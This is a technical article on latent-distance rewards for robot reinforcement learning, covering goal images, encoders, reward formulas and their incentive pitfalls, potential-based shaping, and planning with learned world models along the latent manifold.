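# Learned latent-space distances as reward functions for reinforcement learning

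## Rewards, goal images and encoders

A latent-distance reward is a training signal for robots and other agents that learn by trial and error. A person supplies an image of the desired outcome. A neural network converts that image and each image from the agent's camera into vectors, and the agent earns more reward the closer the two vectors are. The network may have been trained on data from another robot or on videos of people doing housework, or it may come from a general video model. A network trained elsewhere can then provide a reward at each step of a new task, without anyone writing a formula for that task. Whether this works depends on whether closeness between the vectors tracks progress on the task, and on what the agent does in situations where it does not.

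### A robot arm and a block

In reinforcement learning, a system learns from a numerical score instead of from correct answers. For example, in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) simulated a robot arm that must push a block across a table to a mark. The seven-jointed arm has locked fingers, so it can push the block but not grasp it. The block is 5 cm wide, and its starting point and the mark are chosen at random within the same 30 cm square.

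The *state* is the situation at one moment, which here consists of the angles and velocities of the joints and the position, rotation and velocity of the block. At each time step the arm takes an *action*, here a small displacement of the gripper. The *policy* is the rule that maps states to actions. It is usually a neural network, and training changes it. An *episode* is one attempt, from the starting position to the time limit. After every action the arm receives a *reward*, which is a single number.

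The policy should maximise the *return*, the sum of the rewards with later ones scaled down: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. Andrychowicz and colleagues set it to 0.98, so a reward fifty steps away counts for about 36% of an immediate one. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, stress that a state can give little reward now and still be valuable because of where it leads. For example, the arm often has to travel round behind the block before it can push it towards the mark, and the states along that detour don't look like success yet.

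### Sparse and dense rewards

For moving a block to a goal position, the reward that most faithfully represents what the designer wants, with almost nothing added, is a *sparse* one, given only on completion. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) uses a typical version, which is 0 when the block is within 5 cm of its goal and −1 at every other step. But an untrained arm rarely gets the block to the goal, so it receives the same −1 for almost everything it tries. A standard algorithm given only this kind of reward solved none of the three tasks that Andrychowicz and colleagues tested (pushing, sliding, and picking up and placing). *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (2017) reports that sparse rewards also mostly failed with a simulated multi-fingered hand.

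Sparse rewards can work if failed attempts are reused. Andrychowicz and colleagues stored each failed attempt a second time, with the block's final position as the goal. This turned failures into examples of success at a different goal, and the same algorithm then solved all three tasks almost perfectly. In *RoboBallet* (2025), which trains several arms to share reaching tasks, the method did about as well as a carefully tuned step-by-step reward. However, it needs a program that can work out which goal any given state satisfies. This is trivial when the block's coordinates are known, but it is most of the problem when the program has only a camera image.

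A *dense* reward reflects partial progress at every step. The simplest kind, a *coordinate-based* reward, is the negative straight-line distance from the block to the mark. More elaborate *hand-built* rewards add terms for actions such as reaching, grasping and lifting.

All of those terms depend on measurements. A simulator provides object positions directly, but on a real table they have to be measured or estimated. When Andrychowicz and colleagues moved their pick-and-place policy to a physical robot, they had to train a separate network to estimate the block's position from camera images. The policy succeeded in two of five trials because it could not handle small errors in the estimate. After retraining with artificial noise, it succeeded in all five. Those errors were in the policy's input, but they would also have affected a reward computed from the same estimates. Other laboratories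 added sensors. In *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning*, Xie, Singh and colleagues (2018) list thermal cameras and scales for pouring, motion capture for flipping a pancake, and an accelerometer on a door handle. A camera alone can be enough if the reward is computed from an object detector's output, as in *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025). That reward combines the distance from the detected object to a target region, the object's apparent size, and a bonus for overlap above 10%, each with its own cut-offs in pixels.

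The terms also need weights. Andrychowicz and colleagues cite an earlier brick-stacking system whose cost function had five terms that all needed careful balancing. Meta-World, a widely used collection of simulated robot-arm tasks, shows how arbitrary the numbers are. According to *Meta-World+* (2025), its designers first wrote a reward for picking up and placing an object, then edited that formula for each new task. A later version replaced all of these rewards. On the pick-and-place task, the old reward reaches about 1,200 per step at success, while the new one reaches 10.

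Hand-built distance rewards can fail because an agent learns to maximize total reward over many steps. *Using Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Continuous Control of Robotic Arms* (2018) describes a gripper that earned more reward the nearer it came to a target. It learned to circle the target without touching it, because every step spent nearby earned a high reward. The fix was to multiply the reward by the progress made in the current step. Progress rewards can also be exploited. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), on steering an arm around pillars, adds a bonus for every reduction in distance but no matching penalty for retreat, so that the arm can still take detours. On its own, this bonus would reward the arm for repeatedly backing away and returning. The reward also includes a negative distance term, which discourages this behavior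 if the weights are right.

Even the plain coordinate-based reward can backfire on the block. Andrychowicz and colleagues tried several distance-based rewards, with and without their replay method, and none of them solved any task. Some policies learned not to touch the block, because a clumsy arm is as likely to push it the wrong way as the right way, and pushing it the wrong way lowers the reward. I wouldn't generalize this to all dense rewards, since the formulas were simple and the algorithm dates from 2017. But it does show that a formula can score outcomes sensibly and still teach the wrong behavior.

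### The goal image, and why pixels are a poor measure

A *goal image* avoids most of that labour. The designer puts the block on the mark and takes a photograph, which defines the task. Robotics researchers have specified tasks this way since the 1990s. The goal image doesn't specify how to score images that don't match it.

The obvious score is *pixel distance*, the sum of the squared differences between corresponding pixels in the current and goal images. Suppose the arm appears as a bar 80 pixels long and 20 wide, and the block as an 8-by-8 square. Shifting the arm sideways by two pixels changes 320 pixels, 160 along each long edge. Misplacing the block changes at most 128, the 64 it should cover and the 64 it covers instead. If the arm and block contrast equally with the background, an image with the block in the right place and the arm slightly off is 2.5 times as far from the goal,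 in squared distance, as an image with the arm posed perfectly and the block untouched. The misplaced block also changes the same 128 pixels' worth of the image whether it is near its destination or across the table, so the score starts to improve only when the block overlaps its destination.

Srinivas, Jabri and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Planning Networks*, call such a reward "both uninformative and overconstrained". In the example, the reward provides no guidance over most of the table, and maximizing it means matching the arm's pose, the shadows and the lighting, which the task does not require.

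Results on a real robot support this. In *Know Thyself* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2021), a robot arm pushed objects towards positions shown in goal images, choosing its actions by predicting future images and comparing them with the goal. It succeeded in 0 of 30 pushes using pixel distance, and in 22 of 30 using the same predictive network with a measure that treated the robot's pixels separately from the rest of the scene. The comparison somewhat disadvantages pixel distance, because the goal images showed no robot and the arm folded back towards its base, where it would differ less from the goal image. But including the robot would mean photographing it in a plausible finishing pose for every task, which ties the goal image to one robot's body.

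Pixel distance also works poorly for tasks with stages. *Vision-Language Model Predictive Control for Manipulation Planning and Trajectory Generation* (2025) notes that when a robot arm must carry an object from one place to another, pixel distance usually leads it straight to the destination without the object. The measure works well for pressing a button, which has no intermediate stage. It also did tolerably in one of the experiments by Xie and colleagues, on shaping a simulated rope against a clean, fixed background. It fails as scenes become more cluttered and tasks involve more steps, as they do in most settings where robots would be useful.

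### Encoders and their three uses

An *encoder* is a neural network that turns an image or a video into a vector of numbers, typically far fewer than the image has pixels. Each vector is called a *latent*, or embedding, and the space of all vectors the encoder can produce is its *latent space*. The *latent distance* between two images is the distance, usually Euclidean, between their latents. Ideally, training makes this distance depend heavily on the block's position and very little on the lighting.

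How an encoder is trained matters much more than simply having one. Xie and colleagues tested the encoder from an autoencoder, a network trained to compress an image and then reconstruct it. On the rope task it did no better than raw pixels (a median error of 0.59 against 0.54), and on a simulated navigation task it led to success 44% of the time, against 33% for raw pixels. These results are not very surprising, since training to reconstruct an image favors whatever fills the image. *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models* (2021) describes a similar problem with an encoder trained to help predict future images: similarity between latents depended heavily on matching the robot's position as well as the object's.

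Researchers usually *freeze* the encoder, or fix its weights, before the policy starts to learn, so that the reward for the same image doesn't drift during training. However, Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, observe that an improving policy reaches scenes the encoder never saw in training, for which its latents may be arbitrary. They therefore keep training the encoder on the new images.

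An encoder can serve a robot in three ways, and published results often mix them:

- **As the policy's input.** The policy receives latents in place of raw pixels, while the reward comes from somewhere else. A bad encoder makes for a policy with poor eyesight, but the target of training stays correct.
- **As a planner's cost.** A planner uses a predictive model to work out where candidate action sequences would lead, and picks the one whose predicted latent ends nearest the goal's.
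- **As the reward.** The latent distance to the goal image supplies the number that reinforcement learning maximises, step after step, over the whole of training.

This section covers encoders used to compute rewards, though the same network can fill other roles too. Nair and colleagues use one encoder for both the policy's input and its reward, and Srinivas and colleagues train an encoder inside a planner and then reuse it to reward other robots. Evidence about one role only partly applies to another. A policy network that receives latents can learn to ignore the irrelevant dimensions, whereas a plain distance counts all of them. Planners also differ from reinforcement learners because they mostly compare short action sequences. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) found that latent distance can shrink steadily along an expert's demonstration and yet fail to rank the expert's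 next few actions above random ones, which is a problem for a planner with a short horizon. A reinforcement learner might avoid this problem because it adds up rewards over many steps, but it also has thousands of episodes in which to come across images that score well without showing progress toward the goal.

### Other ways to avoid writing a reward

Imitation learning needs no reward because the robot copies an expert's actions. Gammelli and colleagues describe two persistent problems with it: small errors lead the robot into situations the expert never demonstrated, and a robot may be physically unable to do what a differently built expert did. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward from demonstrations and then trains on it. Latent-distance rewards are similar when the encoder learned from demonstrations, though they can be applied to a new task by changing the goal image.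 Success classifiers estimate the probability that an image shows a finished task. Xie and colleagues trained theirs across many tasks so that five example pictures were enough for a new one. They reached 77.8% on the navigation task, but on the rope task the learner often satisfied the classifier without shaping the rope. More recent methods use vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, to score progress. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, adapt one to score a camera frame's progress from 0 to 1, given the task in words and no goal image. *DenseReward* (2026), a similar specialised model, reports an average error of 0.081 in predicting progress, against about 0.29 for general-purpose models. Even so, Verghese and Atkeson (2026), in *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning*, describe latent distance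 to a goal as the approach behind most visual reward models. Their own method instead rewards a robot for moving objects the way people in videos move them.

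## What a latent-distance reward is and what behaviour it favours

Call the encoder φ, the agent's current image o and the goal image g. Write their latent distance, here Euclidean, as

d = ‖φ(o) − φ(g)‖.

Any formula that rises as the latent distance d falls gives a latent-distance reward. All such formulas rank single images in the same order, but the best course of action can still depend on which one is used, because an agent maximises the sum of rewards over many steps.

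### From distance to reward

The simplest latent-distance reward is −d, where d is the distance to the goal in latent space. Srinivas and colleagues start from −d² instead, which is steep far from the goal and nearly flat close to it. Moving from a distance of 1.0 to 0.9 raises this reward by 0.19, while moving from 0.2 to 0.1 raises it by only 0.03.

In their experiments, they replaced the square in the formula with a Huber loss because they had trained their encoder with it. The Huber loss grows like the square for small differences and like a straight line for large ones. They then made the reward e^(−σh), where h is the Huber loss. This keeps the reward between 0 and 1, and training became more stable. The constant σ sets how fast the reward fades with distance. They used σ = 2.5 for a four-legged robot on a short course and σ = 1 for a five-segment arm. For the harder tasks they blended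 the two rewards, 60% with σ = 1 and 40% with σ = 2.5, presumably so that the reward still varied far from the goal but also rose sharply near it.

Latent distances have no natural unit, so some designers rescale them. *XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) trains an encoder on videos of differently shaped agents doing the same task, and uses the reward −d²/κ, where κ is the average distance from the opening frames of the demonstrations to the goal. Dividing the reward by a constant doesn't change which policy is best, but it keeps the reward in a range that suits the learning algorithm.

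Dividing by each episode's own starting distance also changes how much episodes count relative to one another. *Fiatlux* (2026), a simulated task in which a humanoid climbs a ladder and replaces a light bulb, does this with physical distances. Reaching the goal is then worth 1 from any starting point, so a lucky layout cannot outscore an unlucky one. This method fails when the starting distance is close to zero. The old bulb starts in its socket, so *Fiatlux* measures its removal by comparing clearance with a fixed threshold.

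How much risk is worth taking depends strongly on the formula. Suppose the agent is at distance 0.2, with most of a long, fixed-length episode left. It can hold still, or it can make a single attempt at a final move that either completes the task or knocks the object back to distance 1.0. The final column gives the chance of success above which trying gives more reward than holding still.

| Reward per step | At d = 1.0 | At d = 0.2 | At d = 0 | Chance needed |
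|---|---|---|---|---|
| −d | −1 | −0.2 | 0 | 80% |
| −d² | −1 | −0.04 | 0 | 96% |
| e^(−d) | 0.368 | 0.819 | 1 | 71% |
| e^(−2.5d) | 0.082 | 0.607 | 1 | 57% |

The squared form gives almost as much reward for a near miss as for success, so the best policy leaves the task unfinished unless the last move is nearly certain to work. With a sharper exponential, the same move is worthwhile if its chance of success is slightly above 50%. All four rows use the same encoder and images. Real agents can often try again, which lowers all of these thresholds, but the thresholds still differ between formulas.

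### Latent distance as the likelihood of the goal

Nair and colleagues wanted a robot that could practise without anyone supplying goals. Their robot first moves at random and collects images (10,000 for most tasks) to train a *variational autoencoder*. This model's encoder maps each image to a bell-shaped probability distribution, with a mean and a variance along every latent dimension, instead of the single latent an ordinary autoencoder gives. A program can then draw a random latent, treat it as an imagined goal, and reward the robot with −d for approaching it. After training, a person supplies a real goal image.

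The mean of the encoder's distribution can serve as the image's latent. Dividing the difference between this latent and the goal's latent in each dimension by the encoder's standard deviation in that dimension gives a vector whose length is the *Mahalanobis distance* to the goal. Apart from a normalising term, reducing this distance is the same as raising the probability that the encoder assigns to the goal's latent, given the current image.

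Plain Euclidean distance, which drops those weights, did clearly better on a simulated pushing task where only the reward differed. Nair and colleagues suspect that very small variances made some rewards enormous. With a standard deviation of 0.01, for example, a difference of 0.1 counts as 10. They argue that Euclidean distance has the same effect as the weighted version because it also draws the latent towards the goal's. The two agree at the goal but can rank images differently away from it, so the likelihood interpretation is better treated as a motivation for the reward that worked than as a description of it.

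On a physical arm, the full method left a puck an average of 4.5 cm from its goal over 15 trials, against 14.9 cm for a learner that used raw pixels. The two learners differed in the policy's input as well as its reward. In the simulated test, only the reward differed, and the robot learned faster from latent distance than from pixel distance. However, the pixel version was at a disadvantage because, for imagined goals, it had to compare camera images with pictures that the autoencoder had generated.

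### Loitering and giving up early

An exponential reward is positive everywhere, so if reaching the goal ends the episode, the agent can collect more reward by waiting nearby. At distance 0.2 it receives e^(−0.2) = 0.819 per step, and with a discount factor of 0.99, waiting there indefinitely gives a return of 81.9. Reaching the goal gives a single reward of 1, which is less than the agent receives from two steps of waiting. To remove this incentive, the designer can add a completion bonus of more than about 81, or let every episode run to a fixed time limit so that an agent resting on the goal keeps receiving 1 per step.

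A negative reward can encourage the agent to end the episode early. Suppose that in a successful attempt the distance d falls steadily from 1.0 to 0 over fifty steps. Ignoring discounting, the −d rewards add up to about −25. An agent that can end the episode after one step, by falling over or sweeping the object off the table, scores −1, so the best policy is to fail immediately.

Srinivas and colleagues ended an episode whenever their four-legged robot fell. Because their reward was positive, a fall cost the robot everything it could still have earned, and it needed no separate reward for balance. With −d, the same rule would have encouraged falling. (A simulated humanoid under that rule learned to steady itself near the walls.)

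The same two problems occur in adversarial imitation learning, where a network learns to distinguish an agent's behaviour from an expert's and its output serves as the reward. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls them survival bias and termination bias, and recommends rewards that can be positive or negative. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) explains that a positive reward encourages loops and tiny movements close to the expert's states.

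These biases can also make a bad reward look good. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks, includes a world with three states. The agent can move back and forth between two of them until time runs out, or enter the third, which ends the episode. In one version every step is worth +1, so the agent should keep moving, and in the other every step is worth −1, so it should end the episode. A method that learns nothing about the task but assigns a negative reward to every state does well on the −1 version and badly on the +1 version. A latent-distance reward can likewise succeed on a benchmark partly because its sign suits the rule for ending episodes, so that rule is worth checking before crediting the encoder.

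### Rewarding the change in distance

A designer can instead reward each step by how much the distance fell:

r = d(now) − d(next).

*Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training* (Ma, Sodhani and colleagues, 2022) uses this form with VIP, an encoder trained on videos of people. Without discounting, the intermediate distances cancel, so the total reward is the starting distance minus the final one. If the distance goes from 1.0 to 0.6, then 0.8, then 0.3, the agent receives 0.4, −0.2 and 0.5, which add up to 0.7. Any other route between those endpoints would earn the same total.

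The rewards cancel only if the agent is penalised for moving away from the goal. In a well-known 1998 experiment, a simulated cyclist received rewards for progress towards a goal but no penalty for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles to collect the rewards repeatedly. When the reward is the change in distance, a full circle earns exactly zero without discounting. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) gives the cyclist's failure as the motivation for the theorem described below.

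Hovering earns zero as well, so an agent at distance 0.2 gains by finishing even when success ends the episode. An agent far from the goal gains nothing by quitting. The undiscounted form therefore removes both of the biases above. The total also doesn't depend on speed, so arriving at step 10 earns the same as arriving at step 100. Nor does it depend on how close the agent got along the way. An agent that touches the goal and drifts back to 0.5 earns the same as one that never got closer than 0.5.

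Discounting complicates this. Write S for the negative distance, −d, so that the reward is S(next) − S(now). Then split S(next) into two portions, (1 − γ)S(next) and γS(next):

S(next) − S(now) = (1 − γ)S(next) + [γS(next) − S(now)].

If the distance falls from 1.0 to 0.9, S rises from −1.0 to −0.9. With γ = 0.99, the term outside the brackets is 0.01 × (−0.9) = −0.009, and the bracketed term is 0.99 × (−0.9) + 1.0 = 0.109. They add up to 0.100, which is the fall in distance.

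The −0.009 is the ordinary −d reward at a hundredth of its usual size. The shaping theorem covers the bracket's form, so in a task that never ends the bracket does not affect which policy is best. The −0.009 term determines the best policy, even though the bracket contributes about twelve times as much to this step's reward. The change form gives the agent stronger feedback on each step but keeps the same target as −d.

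Ma and colleagues present the identity in this way and say that their reward preserves the optimal policy. That policy is optimal for latent distance, but it may not be optimal for the task. The claim is only approximate for short episodes. Their episodes lasted 50 or 100 steps, and with γ = 0.99 the sum over 50 steps retains an extra term of about 0.6 times the final value of S. This term gives more weight to ending close to the goal, which is probably desirable if the distance is sound.

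*Robo-Dopamine* (2025), which trains a model to estimate a robot's progress, warns against using the plain increment of progress as the whole reward, because the resulting policy can prefer a safe, unfinished state to a risky attempt at completion. In the gamble above, only the final distance counts under the undiscounted change form, so the last move is worth making only if its chance of success is above 80%, as with −d. Under a reward for success alone, any chance above zero would justify the move, because holding still earns nothing.

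### The shaping theorem

*Reward shaping* means adding an extra signal to a task's reward to speed up learning. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell identified a kind of extra signal that is safe in a precise sense. Let R be the task's reward and γ its discount factor, and let Φ, the *potential*, be any fixed function that assigns a number to each state. Train the agent on R + F, where

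F = γΦ(next) − Φ(now).

R + F and R then have the same optimal policies. *Robusta* (2021) restates the converse result, that for any F without this form, there are some dynamics and some task reward for which no policy that is optimal with F is optimal without it. Such an F may still be harmless in a particular task.

The proof sums the discounted extra rewards over T steps. Each intermediate state's potential is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, so these terms cancel and the sum is γ^T Φ(last) − Φ(first). If the task never ends and Φ is bounded, the γ^T term goes to zero as T grows. Every policy's return from a given starting state therefore shifts by the same amount, −Φ(first), and the ranking of policies doesn't change.

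Episodes that end need another condition, because the potential of the last state would otherwise remain in the total. The standard remedy, which Bahrpeyma credits to later work, is to set Φ to zero in every terminal state. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that shaping subtracts on the next step whatever it has just added, and the final step of an episode has no next step.

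Setting the terminal potential to zero has odd-looking consequences when the potential is −d. For example, suppose two failed attempts start at distance 1.0 and last two steps, with γ = 0.99. One reaches distance 0.2 before ending and receives shaping rewards of 0.802 and 0.2. The other stays at 1.0 and receives 0.01 and 1.0. The worse attempt gets the larger final reward, but both discounted totals are exactly 1. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that all attempts that miss the goal tie in this way when success is the only other reward. It leaves terminal potentials in place, which keeps a reward for near misses but gives up the guarantee.

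Since the totals are equal, shaping can help only by changing when reward arrives. For simple learners that store one value estimate per state and action, Bahrpeyma describes adding F as exactly equivalent to starting the estimates at Φ instead of zero, provided the rule for picking actions depends only on differences between estimates. The potential is then an initial guess about how promising each state is, and a bad guess slows learning until experience corrects it. This equivalence does not automatically hold for neural networks.

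The theorem does not cover how much a bad guess slows learning, and a correct optimum is of little use to an agent that stays stuck throughout training. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026), on navigation with a limited view, describes maze experiments in which rewards based on distance to the goal trapped agents in dead ends. In other maze experiments it describes, the length of the shortest open path made a better reward than simple distance.

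The potential Φ must also stay fixed during training, unless each step evaluates the old state with the version of Φ in use when the agent left it and the new state with the version in use when the agent arrived, as a 2012 extension allows. Bahrpeyma warns that the guarantee no longer holds if a program stores old experience and later recomputes only the new state's potential. A designer who keeps training the encoder while using its distances for shaping has to watch for this. Freezing the encoder avoids the problem.

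### Distance as shaping and distance as the whole reward

An encoder's latents might depend on the arm's pose and hardly at all on the block. If the latent distance is added as shaping to a reward for getting the block onto the mark, the agent will move the arm to the wrong places for a while, but the best policy still moves the block, and enough exploration can find it. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this property. It gets its potential from a vision-language model, and the optimal policy stays the same whether or not that model is right. If the latent distance is the agent's only reward, the best policy moves the arm to its pose in the photograph and leaves the block alone, and more training makes the agent better at doing this.

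Bahrpeyma therefore separates shaping from reward replacement and applies the theorem only to shaping. The latent-distance rewards of Nair, Srinivas, Zakka, Ma and their colleagues are all replacements. No external success signal corrects them, so how well they work depends on [whether the distance measures progress](#).

Several recent systems add learned progress to a success signal. *Event2Reward* (2026) freezes its progress model, adds the discounted change in predicted progress to the environment's reward, and sets the potential to zero at terminal states. *Robo-Dopamine* likewise uses its progress estimate as a potential, on top of a reward of 1 for completion. These systems need a way to detect success, which is part of the work that a goal image was supposed to save. But a success detector is still much easier to build than a full reward function, since it only has to recognise the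 finished task.

If a designer adds e^(−d) itself at every step, instead of a discounted difference, the incentive to loiter returns unless the success reward is large enough to outweigh it. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a paper on reward formulas written by language models, similarly warns that any bonus repeated at every step can favour longer attempts and delayed endings.

*GORDON* (2026) trains a small classifier on its frozen latents to detect success in multi-stage manipulation tasks, because some states are close to the goal in latent space but don't count as success. This should sharpen the reward near completion. But the classifier can use only the information the encoder preserves, and a policy that maximises its output is optimal only by the classifier's criterion for success, which may differ from the task's.

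### What counts as the goal

Every formula so far measures distance from a point in latent space. A single goal image is the easiest way to get that point, but it ties the task to a particular camera view. Ma and colleagues tested twelve kitchen tasks from three camera positions and used a separate goal image for each combination.

Averaging the latents of several goal images reduces the influence of accidental details such as the arm's final pose. Zakka and colleagues encode the last frame of every demonstration and use the mean latent as the goal, as does *GORDON*. This works when the encoder gives successful endings similar latents. Suppose instead that an object may go on either of two shelves, and that the latents of the two outcomes sit at −1 and 1 along some dimension. The mean is 0, so both successes are at distance 1 from the goal, while a failure encoded midway between them gets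 the maximum reward.

In *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding*, Schaffer, Elkhayat and colleagues (2026) propose storing the final latent of each successful demonstration separately. For a new outcome, they would average the squared distances to its few nearest neighbours in that store and convert the average into a score with an exponential. An outcome would then need to resemble only a few of the stored successes. This widens the range of outcomes that score well, and the proposal includes tests on near misses with a goal of at most 2% false positives. Their industrial arm placed a cube in a container in 28 of 50 trials after imitating 245 demonstrations, but they have not yet trained a policy on this reward.

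They would also give the score as a reward only once, at the end of an attempt, because similarity to a finished state doesn't usually rise steadily even when the robot is doing everything right. An optional version uses the lowest score over the last few frames, so that a brief resemblance doesn't count. With the reward given only at the end, the robot gains nothing by lingering partway, but it also loses the step-by-step guidance that made latent distance attractive.

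A reference video can supply that guidance. In a *time-indexed* reward, the agent at step 50 earns more the closer its latent is to that of frame 50. Because the goal moves as the task proceeds, the reward can guide an arm around behind a block even though the detour takes it further from the final frame. Zakka and colleagues object that this also fixes the pace and order of the work. A robot that moves correctly at half the demonstrator's speed is compared at step 50 with a stage it will not reach until step 100, and one that clears three objects in a different order loses reward even though the order doesn't matter. The researchers prefer to measure distance to a final goal because agents with different bodies often need different amounts of time and different strategies, and only the outcome has to match.

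## When latent distance measures progress towards the goal

Latent-distance rewards depend on the assumption that the nearer an agent's latent is to the goal's, the less of the task remains. Three distances are relevant, and they can differ. *Straight-line latent distance* is the Euclidean distance between the two latents, the d of the reward formulas. *Step distance* is the number of actions the agent needs to reach the goal, and progress means reducing it. If the goal is directly behind a wall and the only doorway is at the far end of the room, an agent standing at the wall has a large step distance because it has to go round through the doorway. *Distance along the latent surface* lies somewhere between the two. The images an agent can see occupy a small part of latent space, often something like a thin curved sheet, and this distance is the length of the shortest route that stays on the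 sheet. Two points can be close in a straight line but far apart along the sheet, just as two towns on a crumpled road map may touch even though the road between them is long.

Wu, Fan and Zhang (2026), in *Order-Consistent Latent Geometry for Reliable Short-Horizon Planning in World Models*, work out how closely straight-line distance has to follow step distance. Exact agreement is too much to ask, because it would force the latents along every shortest route into a straight line. A weaker condition is enough: moving forward along a shortest route must never take the agent's latent further from any later point on that route. For moments s < t < r on the route, with latents z,

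‖z(t) − z(r)‖ ≤ ‖z(s) − z(r)‖.

Straight-line latent distance to the goal can fall all the way along a route that curves gently, but it rises along part of a route with a hairpin turn. Suppose the shortest route runs down one corridor to a junction and out along another, and the two corridors meet at an angle of 60° in latent space. If the agent is 0.5 from the junction and the goal is 1.0 beyond it, the agent has 1.5 to travel, but its straight-line distance to the goal is 0.87. At the junction, it would have only 1.0 left to travel, but its straight-line distance would have risen to 1.0. An agent that minimizes this distance by planning one step ahead will therefore stay where it is.

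Wu and his co-authors tested how the shape of the latent space affects planning in a star of six corridors. When the latents formed a flat hexagon, with 60° between neighbouring corridors, a planner looking one step ahead reached the goal in 60.0% of cases, and one looking six steps ahead in 79.6%. When the corridors pointed along the positive and negative directions of three axes, so that no two were less than 90° apart, the planner always reached the goal. Adding an unused third dimension to the hexagon did not change the results. The planner had exact predictions throughout, so only the shape of the latent space can explain the failures.

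### Two rooms and a doorway

*LeWorldModel* (2026) introduced LeWM, a *world model*: an encoder together with a predictor that estimates the next latent from recent latents and an action. LeWM learns from recorded images and actions, without rewards. A planner then samples 300 action sequences, predicts the final latent of each, keeps the 30 that end nearest to the goal's latent, and samples new sequences around them. After 30 rounds, the agent carries out the resulting plan. Here and in the other planning experiments below, latent distance is a planner's cost. No policy learns from it as a reward, so the success rates are limited evidence of how well it would work as one.

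LeWM has trouble with what looks like its easiest task, moving a dot from one room to another through a doorway. The dot's position determines the whole image. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) encodes images of the dot at each of 1,882 permitted positions and compares their squared latent distance to a goal with the length of the shortest walkable path. It measures agreement with the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. For the goal the paper examines in detail, the correlation was 0.91 among positions within 12 pixels of it, but −0.17 over both rooms.

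The latent distance stops being informative far from the goal, and it also has local minima away from the goal. In one failed episode, the dot settled beside the doorway, 83 pixels from the goal by the shortest path, where the latent distance was lower than at about 97% of positions. The dot got stuck in a region like this in every failed episode.

On all four of LeWM's tasks, the typical latent distance rises over a short range and then flattens. *Time-to-Goal* (Yu and Ye, 2026) explains why this can happen. The average squared distance between two frames of a recording, k steps apart, equals a term for the spread of the latents minus twice a term for how strongly the two frames vary together. As k grows, the frames become less related, the second term stops changing, and the average distance settles at a level set by the spread. LeWM's training also pushes its 192-dimensional latents towards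 a standard normal distribution in every direction. If they followed it exactly, the squared distance between two unrelated images would average 384, with a standard deviation of only about 39, so nearly all pairs of unrelated images would be about equally far apart.

The latents still encode the dot's position, however. You et al. used several methods to reduce the latents to two dimensions. Methods that rely only on each latent's nearest neighbours recovered the layout of the rooms, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.92 between distances in the resulting map and physical distances. Methods that try to preserve straight-line geometry folded the rooms onto each other, and their correlations were only 0.32 and 0.52. This would be expected if the latents lie on a curved sheet, where short straight lines stay close to the sheet and long ones leave it.

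### A cost that follows the latents

If that explanation is right, measuring along the sheet should fix the planner. You and colleagues estimate this distance with a graph, leaving LeWM and the planner unchanged:

1. Encode 5,000 stored images, each from a different recording. Each latent becomes a node.
2. Join two nodes if each is among the other's 15 nearest, and give the link the length of the straight line between them. If the graph is in pieces, join the pieces at their narrowest gaps.
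3. Compute the shortest path between every pair of nodes and store the results.
4. To score a candidate, connect its predicted latent to its four nearest nodes, and do the same for the goal. Take the cheapest of the sixteen combinations of getting onto the graph, following a path and getting off again.
5. If the candidate and the goal are already within each other's neighbourhood, use the straight line instead.

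For example, a candidate might be 0.2 from one node, which is connected by a path of length 3.1 to a second node, 0.3 from the goal. The candidate's total distance to the goal is then 3.6, even if the straight-line distance across the gap is only 1.0.

The table below gives success rates over 300 start-goal pairs, each tried with three random seeds. Near goals were 25 steps from the start in the recording. Far goals were 75 steps away in the two rooms and 100 steps away elsewhere.

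| Task | Near, straight line | Near, graph | Far, straight line | Far, graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms | 91.4% | 99.8% | 27.3% | 94.6% |
| Two-jointed arm | 99.6% | 99.4% | 80.6% | 100% |
| Moving a cube | 47.6% | 57.9% | 34.8% | 50.6% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 90.6% | 91.2% | 12.8% | 27.9% |

Most of the graph's gain on far goals in the two rooms comes from following the paths. The graph also penalizes any predicted latent that lies far from stored ones, which might help by stopping the planner from choosing bad predictions. To test this explanation, You and colleagues kept the same nodes and connections to them but replaced the stored path lengths with straight-line distances between nodes. Success on far goals in the two rooms was then 41.3%. Quadrupling the number of candidates for the straight-line planner added at most 3.2 percentage points on any task.

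A stricter control removed prediction errors by running each candidate's actions in the simulator and encoding the resulting image. On 100 pairs with far goals in the two rooms, the success rate rose from 94% to 100% with the graph cost but fell from 24% to 19% with straight-line distance. With perfect predictions, the straight-line planner also failed on 16 near goals. From each place where it stopped, moving straight towards the goal at first increased the latent distance. The ordinary predictor had solved 11 of these cases, perhaps because its errors sometimes lowered the predicted distance for the right move.

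Even with perfect predictions, the graph cost solved only 74% of far cube tasks and 36% of far block-pushing tasks. You et al. suggest that contact causes the failures. A gripper a few millimetres from a cube looks much like one holding it, but only the second can lift it. If the encoder maps these two states to nearby latents, measuring distance along paths between stored latents won't separate them.

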